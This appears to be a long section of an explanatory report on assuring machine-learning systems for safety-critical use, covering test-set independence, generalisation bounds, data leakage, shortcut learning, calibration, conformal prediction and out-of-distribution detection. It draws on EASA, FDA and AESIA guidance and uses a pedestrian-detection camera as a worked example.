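Developers can then choose a simpler model, collect more data or use regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training. They can also watch for training error that keeps falling after validation error has begun to rise, which is typically how overfitting shows. EASA has applicants keep the training curves on record.

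The validation score of the winning version is better than its true performance, even if everyone has worked honestly. For example, 100 versions of the camera's model might all miss 5% of pedestrians. If the developers try each version on 1,000 validation encounters and the versions make unrelated errors, the luckiest will appear to miss only about 3.4%, and the developers will choose that one. In practice the versions share many errors, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't change its direction. A fresh test set removes the bias, provided that the developers use the set only once. This is why EASA warns that changes made after the test may invalidate the test set.

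The test set also has to be independent of the other two. EASA says that for safety-related applications it should share no data points with them, but that some overlap might be acceptable for less critical ones. Even the strict rule is too weak for video, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points that show the same person in the same place. If a maker shuffles all its frames before splitting them, the test set will contain near-copies of training pictures. The 2021 medical principles are better because they tell developers to consider dependence that comes from patients, sites and how the data were acquired. The camera's maker could follow the same idea by assigning each drive, or better, each district, to a single set.

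### What a generalisation bound can guarantee

EASA wants more than a good test score. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound is a mathematical guarantee that the generalisation gap is smaller than some number, with a stated probability. EASA's paper gives one from statistical learning theory as an example:

gap < √{ [d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n }

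Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails (for instance 0.05), and d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the complexity of a family of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. For example, straight lines can sort three points on a sheet of paper in every possible way, as long as the points don't lie in a row. They can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

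The idea behind the formula is that a flexible family of models can fit almost anything, including noise, so its success on the training data proves little unless there are many more examples than it could fit regardless of their labels. With a VC dimension of one million, which is not much for a network that interprets pictures, and a million training examples, the bound is √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83. A camera system that made no errors in training could then miss up to 83% of pedestrians without violating the bound. A hundred million examples would lower the bound to 0.23, and the maker would need about 124 billion to lower it to 0.01.

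Real networks usually do far better than this. The formula has to hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution of data, so it covers a worst case that hardly ever occurs. EASA concedes on the page after the demand that, for large models such as neural networks, the bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It hopes for tighter bounds in the future and meanwhile points to ones that rely on a large test set instead of the model's complexity.

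A bound of this second kind is simple to derive. Once the model is fixed, each test example is either right or wrong, and the measured error is an average of n such results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average is likely to stray from the true error:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 test examples, the measured error is within about 0.014 of the true error with 95% confidence. This bound is the same whether the model has a thousand parameters or a billion.

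| Number of examples | Training bound, VC dimension 1,000 | Training bound, VC dimension 1,000,000 | Bound from a separate test set of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.55 | None | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.087 | 0.83 | 0.0014 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.23 | 0.00014 |

The test-set bound holds only if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the data in use. If the 10,000 pictures show only 200 streets, and the model tends to get all the pictures of a street right or all of them wrong, the maker has closer to 200 independent examples, and the bound widens to about 0.10. If scooters appear on the streets the year after the test, the bound no longer applies, because the distribution has changed.

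Even at its best, a bound of 0.014 is coarse for a safety-critical task, as it is 140 times the miss rate of 1 in 10,000 that the camera's maker wanted to prove. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it covers error rates of any size. When a camera has missed nobody in 10,000 independent encounters, the rule of three gives a much tighter limit of 3 in 10,000. Calculating how many encounters are enough therefore already provides a generalisation bound, and a tighter one for rare errors.

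It is unclear what LM-04 adds for a deep network. EASA sets no maximum for the bound, so 0.83 would satisfy the wording, though an assessor would be unlikely to accept it. The applicant could instead derive the bound from the test set. But under Objective LM-14, the applicant should also verify the anticipated bounds using the test set, and a bound cannot be verified with the data that produced it. The applicant would need a second set of untouched data, or EASA would have to accept that the two objectives amount to one request for a large and independent test.

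The demand is still only advice, though NPA 2025-07 could lead to a formal requirement. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the notice is meant to help prepare for requirements on AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming. Applicants will not know whether they must supply bounds, or what kind, until EASA settles the final text.

### The MLEAP experiments

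EASA commissioned a two-year research project to find out how applicants might meet its harder objectives. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks. They tried methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on three aviation uses.

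One use was speech recognition for air traffic control, where the aim was to get no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise and different accents, including French and Chinese ones. Another was a system that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its rules exist as large tables, which the network has to reproduce in a more compact form. ACAS Xu is an unusual case for overfitting because the correct answer is known for every entry in the tables, while there is no equivalent table of all possible dents.

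The results for generalisation bounds fit the arithmetic above. The selected bounds were precise for networks of moderate size, giving some confidence that the behaviour seen in testing would continue, but inconclusive for deep networks. Bounds also behaved differently from one network design to another, and the review of earlier research found that some popular measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model with a better value tends to do worse on new data. An applicant free to choose among bounds might well choose one that makes the model look better than it is.

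The team had less success with the data. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and drew on over 80 references for ways to assess them. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors. Most had been built for another purpose, such as measuring how similar two samples are, and an expert had to interpret the results. They gave some useful information about tables and pictures, but the attempt with speech data produced nothing helpful. Galibert and colleagues say that much more scientific work is needed, particularly for systems other than classifiers.

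The tested methods could not establish on their own that the test data resemble the data in use. This is a more serious limitation than the weak bounds for deep networks. A large test set is a reasonable substitute for those bounds, but the test-set bound assumes this resemblance. The methods can still reveal gaps, such as an empty region in a plot of the camera's pictures where wheelchair users should be, which shows the maker what to collect next. A plot without obvious holes is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

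The project also questioned accuracy figures such as 95%, because whether they are acceptable depends on which errors remain. An inspection system whose errors are all scratches in the paint may be perfectly useful, but the same accuracy is unacceptable if the errors are all one kind of dent that weakens the fuselage. The team therefore recommends analysing the remaining errors and their distribution, and tying the technical metrics to what the whole system needs.

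### Leakage

Data leakage occurs when the model or its developers have information during testing that would not be available after deployment, so the test scores overstate how well the model will perform in use. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares the worst cases to handing out the answers before an exam.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) distinguishes eight types of data leakage, in three groups. The first group covers faulty separation of training and test data. Some researchers have no test set. Others split the data only after using all of it to fill in missing values or select the most informative inputs, or they overlook duplicates that appear in both sets.

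In the second group, the model receives an input that it should not have. One study predicted which patients had high blood pressure, and its inputs included whether they took drugs for it. A similar mistake could occur with the pedestrian camera if its maker trained the model on recorded drives and included data from the car, such as when the brake pedal was pressed. The human drivers braked when they saw somebody, so the model would learn that braking means a pedestrian. It would do very well on other recorded drives, but in use it would have to recognise the pedestrian before anyone had touched the brake.

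The third group covers test data that differ from the situation the claim is about. For example, a forecasting model may be tested on years that precede its training data, so it has already learned from events after the ones it is asked to predict. Keeping training and test data separate does not prevent this problem or the one with the brake pedal.

In a preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in 329 papers. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), gives 294. By May 2024, a Princeton University web page with the preprint's title, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers from 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they come from reviews that someone chose to write about problems in their own field. They are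 probably undercounts, because most reviewers read only the papers and did not examine the code or data.

The survey's case study suggests that people can miss serious errors if they only read a paper. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which several papers in leading journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. They found leakage in all four papers that made this claim. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to rerun the analyses to find them.

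An assessor who receives only a written report on the pedestrian camera is in the same position as the readers of those papers. EASA's guidance helps by asking the applicant to keep the datasets and the tools that processed them under version control, trace the data back to their source and show that each processing step is reproducible. An assessor could use these records to rerun the split and look for near-copies, if the applicant shares them and someone funds the work.

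All this evidence comes from science. Kapoor and Narayanan note that product developers, unlike scientists, can test a model by deploying it on a small scale. For the camera, that would be acceptable only if the model ran while a human drove, without alerting the driver or controlling the brakes. Such a trial would expose the brake-pedal error within a day or so, because the model would keep detecting pedestrians just after the driver had braked for them.

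### Shortcuts and the COVID-19 models

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the data but not reliably in the world. If most of the pedestrians in the camera's photographs are on zebra crossings, the model may learn to look for the stripes. It will still pass the test, even though no information has leaked from the test set, because the test photographs come from the same collection and show the same pattern. Checking its errors for systematic patterns, as EASA recommends, won't help much either, because the shortcut mostly produces correct answers in this collection.

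Models that detect COVID-19 in chest scans became the standard cautionary example. Researchers built many of them early in the pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce, and took images from wherever they could. In 2021 Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on such models. Princeton University's list records pitfalls in 16 of them, including missing test sets, duplicate images in the training and test data, and biased samples. The 2022 preprint had counted all 62 as affected, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

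A biased sample can lead a model to learn a shortcut. If the scans with COVID-19 come from adults in intensive care and the healthy scans come from a children's hospital, a model can score almost perfectly by telling adults from children, but it would be useless on an adult ward. Duplicates can enter a dataset when a team merges two public collections without knowing that one already contains images from the other.

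Later reviews on the same list still found basic errors. Gidwani and colleagues reported pitfalls in 39 of 50 radiology papers in 2022, Akay and colleagues in 27 of 65 medical papers in 2023, and Kwong and colleagues in 3 of 15 in 2024. The reviewers looked at different kinds of papers and applied different criteria, so these figures don't show a trend. Publication in a good journal doesn't rule out such errors. AI Snake Oil mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that other researchers had cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage.

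Developers can test for a shortcut if they suspect what it might be. The camera's maker could paint the pedestrian out of a picture and leave the zebra crossing. If the model still reports a person, it was relying on the crossing. The maker could also collect pictures of people far from any crossing and compare the miss rate with that for people at crossings. Guessing the shortcut is difficult because nobody knows in advance every pattern that a network might have found in a million photographs.

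### Testing on data from elsewhere

External validation can catch some of the shortcuts that nobody anticipated. Developers test the finished model on data from places or periods not used to build it. A shortcut that depends on one hospital's scanner or one city's road markings is likely to fail in this test. IDx-DR lost about ten percentage points of sensitivity between the laboratory and the clinics. Epic's sepsis model, a warning system for hospital patients, also did worse in an outside evaluation than its developer had reported.

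EASA's rules for reuse include something similar. If a company has approval for a system at one airport and wants to install it at another, it should collect data for the new conditions, provide generalisation bounds again and repeat the tests of the trained model. EASA also has applicants test the model on its final hardware with the real system's interfaces and sensors, which would reveal a difference between the camera used in development and the one behind the windscreen.

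The number of outside places matters more than the number of pictures. Testing a camera developed in Munich on 50,000 pictures from Hamburg covers only one new city, with the same traffic signs and similar cars. Testing it on 5,000 pictures from each of ten cities would reveal more, including how much the miss rate varies between cities. The maker should also decide beforehand what drop in performance it would accept, as with any other pass mark.

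If the maker adds the Hamburg pictures to the training data after a poor result there, it has to run the next test in another city that isn't in the training data.

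## Measuring how uncertain a prediction is

A pedestrian detection camera that works well in ten cities will still make some mistakes. Each detection therefore needs a number that reflects how likely it is to be wrong, so that the car can slow down gently for doubtful detections instead of having only two options, an emergency stop or driving on.

### What regulators ask for

In Guide 9, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) says providers should attach to each output "a measure of uncertainty associated with the accuracy of that output", according to Mondaq. AESIA (2025) expects a draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. In Guide 10, AESIA makes the organisation using a system responsible for monitoring its accuracy, bias and uncertainty through displays that the provider supplies. A hospital, for example, can monitor uncertainty this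 way only if the displayed figures are reliable.

In its more detailed draft of January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to give a confidence interval with every performance figure on the device's label and to explain any calibration of the model's output. It also asks for information on how uncertain the device's outputs are, which its reviewers need to interpret those outputs. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the agency listed the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months.

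EASA has studied the subject with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) treat uncertainty estimation as part of the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system. Their example is a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images and passes its detections to tracking software. The report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectation about future certification.

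Tracking software typically gives each new measurement a weight that depends on its stated uncertainty, so a wrong uncertainty does real damage. Suppose that the tracker expects another aircraft at 1,000 metres, give or take 100, and the network reports 1,200 metres, give or take 50. Weighting each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty gives

(1,000/100² + 1,200/50²) / (1/100² + 1/50²) = 1,160 metres

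If the network's typical error is really 200 metres, the estimated distance should have been 1,040 metres, so the network's overconfidence made the estimate 120 metres too high.

### One prediction or a measured error rate

In these documents, "uncertainty" can mean the uncertainty of a single prediction, such as a 70% chance that the shape beside the van is a person, or the uncertainty of a test result, such as the confidence interval around the sensitivity of IDx-DR. That interval describes how well the researchers know the device's average performance, and it is the same whether a patient's photograph is perfect or blurred. A trial with ten times as many patients would have made the interval about a third as wide without making any single diagnosis more certain.

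AESIA's request, as Mondaq words it, is ambiguous on this point. Accuracy is measured over many outputs, since a single output is either right or wrong. A provider could therefore print "accuracy 95%, plus or minus 1" beside every result and claim to have complied, without telling the user how uncertain that particular result is. The generalisation bounds that EASA requests in Objective LM-04 also concern average performance.

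The FDA draft separates the two quantities more clearly but adds another. Where no other rule says how to describe the uncertainty of a device's outputs, the agency suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is how similar the results are when the same operator measures the same patient again with the same device, and reproducibility is how similar they are when the operators and devices change. Both are useful to know, especially for a phone app that photographs moles in whatever light the user has. However, an app can have perfect repeatability and still call the same melanoma harmless every time. The FDA notes that these studies do not measure the patient's true condition, so they can't show how often the output is wrong.

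### Noise and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a distant figure may cover only a dozen pixels, too few for even an expert to tell a person from a post. More photographs of the same kind would not remove this uncertainty, though a sharper camera might. The second is a gap in what the model has learned, called epistemic uncertainty. For example, the training data may include very few wheelchair users. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by adding suitable examples.

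The National Academies point to linear regression as a classical case in which one interval combines both. Suppose that engineers measure a car's stopping distance with n different loads and fit a straight line. For a new load x, the standard error of the prediction is

s · √[ 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ]

Here s is the typical scatter of the measurements around the line, and x̄ is the average load. The 1 under the root represents noise. The other two terms represent uncertainty about where the line runs. Together they shrink with more measurements and grow with distance from the average load. With 25 measurements, the standard error is 1.02s at the average load, almost all of it from noise, and 2.24s at a load ten standard deviations above the average.

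Even this wider interval assumes that the line stays straight. If an overloaded car's brakes overheat, the stopping distance may be far outside the interval. This problem is worse for neural networks, because they can fit so many shapes between and beyond their training examples. The percentage a network normally reports does not separate noise from lack of knowledge. A network trained without examples of wheelchair users may report 99% confidence that the road is empty when one is crossing it.

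Disagreement among the experts who supply the correct answers also adds noise to medical data. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in these answers, called the reference standard, and to assess how much clinicians differ from one another and how much each clinician's own answers vary on the same case.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. To check this, testers sort predictions into groups, or bins, with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of the groups:

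ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate_b − confidence_b|

Suppose that the camera reports a pedestrian 1,000 times. In 800 cases it is 95% confident and in 90% of them somebody is there. In the other 200 it is 70% confident and right 80% of the time. Then

ECE = 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.80 − 0.70| = 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06

The choice of bins affects the ECE. Over all 1,000 detections, the average confidence is 90% and the success rate is 88%, so a tester who used a single bin would report an ECE of 0.02. That figure would hide a dangerous error, because the overconfidence in the large group partly cancels the underconfidence in the small one. If the car brakes only for detections above 75% confidence, it ignores all 200 in the small group, and 160 of those are real people.

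A useless confidence figure can also have a low ECE. If the camera attached 88% to every detection, its ECE would be exactly zero, but the figure would no longer show which detections were more doubtful. Testers therefore also need to measure how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration is measured on a sample, so it has sampling error. The 80% success rate in the small group comes from 200 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 85%. Very high confidence is the hardest to check. The maker would need about 30,000 detections with a stated confidence of 99.99%, all of them correct, to show that this figure is justified, by the same calculation as for the camera's miss rate. For devices that give a risk score, the FDA lists calibration plots, which are curves comparing predicted with observed rates, as one possible evaluation method, but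 it sets no maximum error.

### Temperature scaling

The cheapest correction leaves the network alone and adjusts its confidence afterwards. A network first produces a raw score for each possible answer and then turns the scores z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before that step:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

If "person" has a score of 3 and "no person" has a score of 0, the network's confidence that a person is present is 95% with T = 1 and 82% with T = 2. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit labelled examples held back from training. They need few examples because they are setting only one number. Changing T never changes which answer is most likely, so it doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

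A single temperature can't correct every error, though. In the example with 1,000 detections, a temperature of 1.34 would lower the 95% group to the correct 90%, but it would also lower the other group from 70% to 65%, when the correct figure is 80%. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no questions, multiplies the score by one number and adds another. With two adjustable numbers, it could correct both groups here, though perhaps not a third.

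Neither method adds to what the network has learned. If its predictions about wheelchair users are overconfident and the held-back examples include no wheelchair users, the correction can't account for that error.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Developers can check for lack of knowledge by training several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point. They average the networks' predictions and treat disagreement as a warning. For example, given a picture of a wheelchair user, five networks might put the probability of a person at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.20, an average of 0.64. For a blurred figure in the distance, all five might give 0.64. The averages are identical, but only the first set of predictions has the disagreement that indicates a picture the networks have not learned to handle.

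The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), and for an ensemble it splits into two parts. For the wheelchair user:

0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230 = 0.127 (noise) + 0.103 (disagreement)

The noise term is the average of p(1 − p) over the five networks, and the disagreement term is the variance of their answers. The disagreement term is zero for the blurred figure.

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing power of one, which matters in a car that processes 30 pictures a second. The networks can also all be wrong, because they were trained on the same photographs. If those photographs include no wheelchair users, the networks may give different predictions when one appears, as in the example, or they may all predict an empty road.

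Bayesian methods extend the idea from a handful of networks to all possible settings w of one network. Each setting gets a weight according to how well it fits the training data and the developers' prior assumptions:

P(person | picture, data) = ∫ P(person | picture, w) · P(w | data) dw

Nobody can calculate this integral for a network with millions of settings, so developers approximate it. In variational inference, they replace the true distribution of the settings with a simpler one, often a separate bell curve for each setting. In Monte Carlo dropout, which is simpler still, they switch off a random share of the network's units, run the picture through, and repeat this perhaps 30 times with different units switched off. The spread of the answers measures the uncertainty. The method needs only one trained network but 30 runs per picture, and the spread depends partly on what share of the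 units the developers choose to switch off. The percentages from both approximations need a calibration test like any others.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. The National Academies show three pictures of a fox squirrel, each harder to classify than the last, and list for each the animals and objects that a classifier can't rule out. All three sets contain "fox squirrel", and the method is designed so that the set contains the right answer in 99% of cases.

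Suppose that a clinic wants 90% coverage from a model that grades eye disease as none, mild or severe. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developers set aside 999 patients with known diagnoses who played no part in training.
2. For each patient, they calculate a score, here 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff, because (999 + 1) × 0.90 = 900.
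4. For a new patient, the set contains every grade whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With a cutoff of 0.7, the set includes each grade with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 92%, 6% and 2% gets the single answer "none". One with 45%, 40% and 15% gets "none or mild", so a doctor should review the case.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking. This guarantees a 90% chance that it is among the first 900 (or slightly more if there are ties). The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets become longer, and they are useless once they contain every grade. A pedestrian detector has only two answers, "person" and "no person", so a set containing both indicates only that the car should be careful.

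The 90% is also an average over all patients. If the sets contain the right grade for 95% of patients in nine-tenths of the population and for only 45% in the remaining tenth, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The method meets its guarantee even though it fails more than half the patients in the smaller group. In its draft, the FDA asks for separate results for subgroups. But unless the manufacturer makes a claim about a particular subgroup, the study doesn't need enough patients to draw a firm conclusion about each one.

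Developers can calculate a separate cutoff for each group they know about. This makes coverage less predictable, because it depends on which patients happen to be in the calibration set, and each group has fewer of them. With 999 calibration patients, the true coverage will usually lie between 88% and 92%. For a group with only 99, the range is about 83% to 95%. Developers also can't calculate a separate cutoff for a group they haven't thought of.

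### Calibration when conditions change

All of these methods rely on examples that resemble the cases the system will handle in use. The National Academies say that developers need to calibrate for the conditions after deployment, which are the ones they know least about.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested how reliable uncertainty estimates are when the data shifts away from what the model was trained on. They compared several methods, including temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles, on increasingly distorted images and on text and advertising data. Calibration got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on undistorted images but often fell behind under strong shift, so a good result on ordinary test data did not predict a good result on altered data. Ensembles did best overall, even with only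 about five networks.

Models have improved since then, but the problem remains. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on eight image tasks with naturally occurring shifts. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles were still among the most effective methods. Newer techniques designed for shift did not necessarily beat simpler ones, and better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Both studies cover only a selection of shifts, so the maker of a pedestrian camera still has to measure calibration on its own pictures, including ones taken in new cities and through dirty lenses.

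Developers can sometimes recalibrate a model during use. The National Academies note that a self-driving car gets data within seconds on where nearby cars and pedestrians went, which is enough to keep adjusting a simple parameter such as a temperature. A clinic, by contrast, may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis. Even in the car, pedestrians missing from the model's predictions can't inform the adjustment, because there is no prediction to compare with what they did. In aviation, such adjustment might also conflict with EASA's rule against learning during operation, because the temperature is learned from data.

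When no true answers are available, AESIA's Guide 10 suggests confidence-based performance estimation, which uses the model's own confidence to estimate its accuracy. For the 1,000 detections above, the average confidence would suggest that 900 were right, when the true number was 880. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the model is calibrated. The guide distinguishes between a change in the inputs and a change in what the same inputs mean. In the second case, the model's confidence stays the same while its answers become wrong, so this method can't detect the drop in accuracy.

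### Predictions with many parts

Unlike the examples so far, many safety-critical tasks do not have a short list of possible answers. A medical system may have to predict the position, shape and volume of a tumour, and a self-driving car may have to predict the path of everyone around it. The National Academies observe that each new problem seems to need its own way of representing uncertainty, and they call for a general methodology (research gap 6).

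A common shortcut is to describe the uncertainty with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions. The committee says this often fits poorly. Suppose a woman at the kerb is equally likely to wait or step out, so in two seconds she will be either on the pavement or three metres into the road. A single bell curve fitted to both outcomes peaks one and a half metres into the road, where she is unlikely to be in either case.

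Calibrating such predictions is harder still. A car might predict the paths of ten pedestrians, with each prediction region having a 95% chance of containing the true path. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten regions are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the errors occur together, for example because it has started to rain, the chance could be quite different. Checking the predictions for each pedestrian separately would not show whether the errors are independent. The National Academies describe current calibration of complex uncertainty representations as ad hoc and call for a general methodology here too (research gap 7).

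### Whether a system could fail

The requests differ widely on the six items that a test has to specify. EASA's research with Daedalean has no column in the table because it contains no requests to applicants.

| What a test must fix | AESIA, as Mondaq summarises it: uncertainty with each output | FDA draft: uncertainty of device outputs | FDA draft: uncertainty of measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
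| Property | How uncertain the output is | How uncertain the output is | Performance, such as sensitivity |
| Metric | Open | Repeatability or reproducibility, if no other rule applies | Confidence interval |
| Threshold | None | None | Manufacturer sets a goal beforehand and justifies it clinically |
| Test conditions | Open | Repeated measurements with the same or different operators and devices | Independent data, for example from at least three US sites |
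| Sample size and confidence | Open | Open | Enough patients for adequate statistical power; usually 95% |
| Consequence of failing | None; the guide does not bind | None stated | The study misses its goal, and the FDA weighs the evidence |

The FDA specifies a nearly complete test for measured performance. It generally does not accept a main analysis based only on the best estimate. It expects manufacturers to compare the limit of the confidence interval with a goal set in advance, as in the IDx-DR trial. It also asks for intervals that account for several measurements from one patient.

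A manufacturer could easily meet the requests about single outputs. A camera that reported 95% confidence for every detection would satisfy the wording in Mondaq's summary, even if half its detections were wrong. Similarly, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain any calibration they have done, so a manufacturer could meet that request without doing any.

A complete requirement for the camera might be that detections with a stated confidence of 99% are right at least 98% of the time. The maker would have to show this with 95% statistical confidence, in cities not used in development, and separately for low sun and other daylight. If the camera failed, the braking software could not use its confidence figure. A camera that is right 99% of the time would need roughly 1,000 independent detections at 99% stated confidence in each kind of light to have an 80% chance of passing. If 1 detection in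 50 occurs in low sun, the maker would need to collect at least 50,000 detections on ordinary drives or send a test team out when the sun is low.

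## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Calibration tests use the kinds of picture the maker has collected. On the road, the camera will eventually film something else, such as people in carnival costumes or a street full of smoke, and the system's stated confidence may then be a poor guide to whether it is right. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that scores how unfamiliar each picture is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

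### Outside the domain, or inside it but not learned

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) from inputs that are inside it but that the model has not learned. In the paper's example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but the model may not have learned it because only a few training photographs show it. Gaps can also arise during training when developers choose the settings that give the best overall score, because the resulting model may have failed to learn one particular sign.

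The car doesn't need to examine the Chinese sign, because its satellite navigation shows that the car has left Europe. Location, light and speed don't reveal a rare European sign, because all three are within their limits. The maker can find some of these gaps in the training data beforehand by checking how well the data cover the ODD. For the rest, the detector must rely on the image alone.

Hodge and colleagues also list reasons why inputs change after deployment. The weather may be worse than the designers planned for, or a camera mounting may wear out and start to vibrate. One piece of software may work in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. An alarm can therefore be the first sign of a fault outside the model.

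### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 Concept Paper brings up OOD inputs both during use and in the tests beforehand. Objective DA-02 requires the applicant to write down what the learned component has to do, including monitoring the ODD and detecting OOD inputs. Objective EXP-05 asks for a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". If the pedestrian camera's ODD included dusk, a range check would accept every picture taken at dusk. A distribution check could reveal that a particular car drives at dusk every day, even though dusk made up only 2% of the training data.

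Under Objective LM-13, EASA asks the applicant to verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. It mentions out-of-distribution test cases in the "anticipated" means of compliance below the objective, not in the objective itself, and does the same under Objective IMP-10 for the version that runs in the finished product. The wording leaves open what counts as a correct result. If a daylight-only camera is tested in a snowstorm, it might pass by detecting a pedestrian anyway or by raising an alarm. The applicant has to decide before the test which of these is correct.

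The term "out of distribution" is also loose. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition under which data from a different time than the training data, and possibly from different conditions, "are likely to be out of distribution". On a strict reading, that covers everything a camera films after it is sold, so an applicant has to specify how different from the training data a picture must be to count as out of distribution.

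All these requests are advice for now. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the full title of NPA 2025-07, which mentions detailed specifications and "acceptable means of compliance and guidance material". If EASA ever sets a number for missed inputs or false alarms, it would probably appear in the means of compliance.

### What the detectors compute

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible combinations, and that part is hard to describe. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest reducing pictures to a few numbers and testing those. If these numbers don't fit the expected distribution, neither do the pictures. But the test can miss a strange picture if it has ordinary values on everything the detector measures.

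The detector that needs the least computation uses the softmax confidence, which the network already produces and which is the probability it gives its most likely answer. The detector might flag every picture with a confidence below 80%. This method fails when the network is confident and wrong, which can happen on inputs very unlike the training data. In a demonstration at Daedalean, a network that looks for aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures had included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a cone-like part.

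Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between the network's raw scores. If "person" has a score of 10 and "no person" a score of 7, the confidence is 95%. It is also 95% if the scores are 1 and −2. The energy score takes account of their overall size:

E = −ln Σ e^(zᵢ)

The first picture has an energy of −10.05 and the second −1.05. Networks tend to produce larger raw scores for familiar pictures, so the second picture's higher energy suggests that it is less familiar. But a cone that looks enough like a helicopter can also get large scores.

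Other detectors use an earlier stage of the network, at which it has condensed the picture into perhaps a few hundred numbers called features. They measure how far these are from the features of the training pictures. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new picture, μ is the average list for the training pictures, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. A picture two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, which is ordinary. A picture two standard deviations above average on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual alone. The method can miss unusual pictures because the network learned its features to find people, and those features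 may not reflect what makes a picture unusual.

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses a picture into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train it only on familiar pictures, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The detector's score is the reconstruction error, which is the average difference between the original and the copy. A small object may barely change this average. If a wheelchair user fills 1% of the picture and the error there is ten times the normal level, the overall error rises by 9%.

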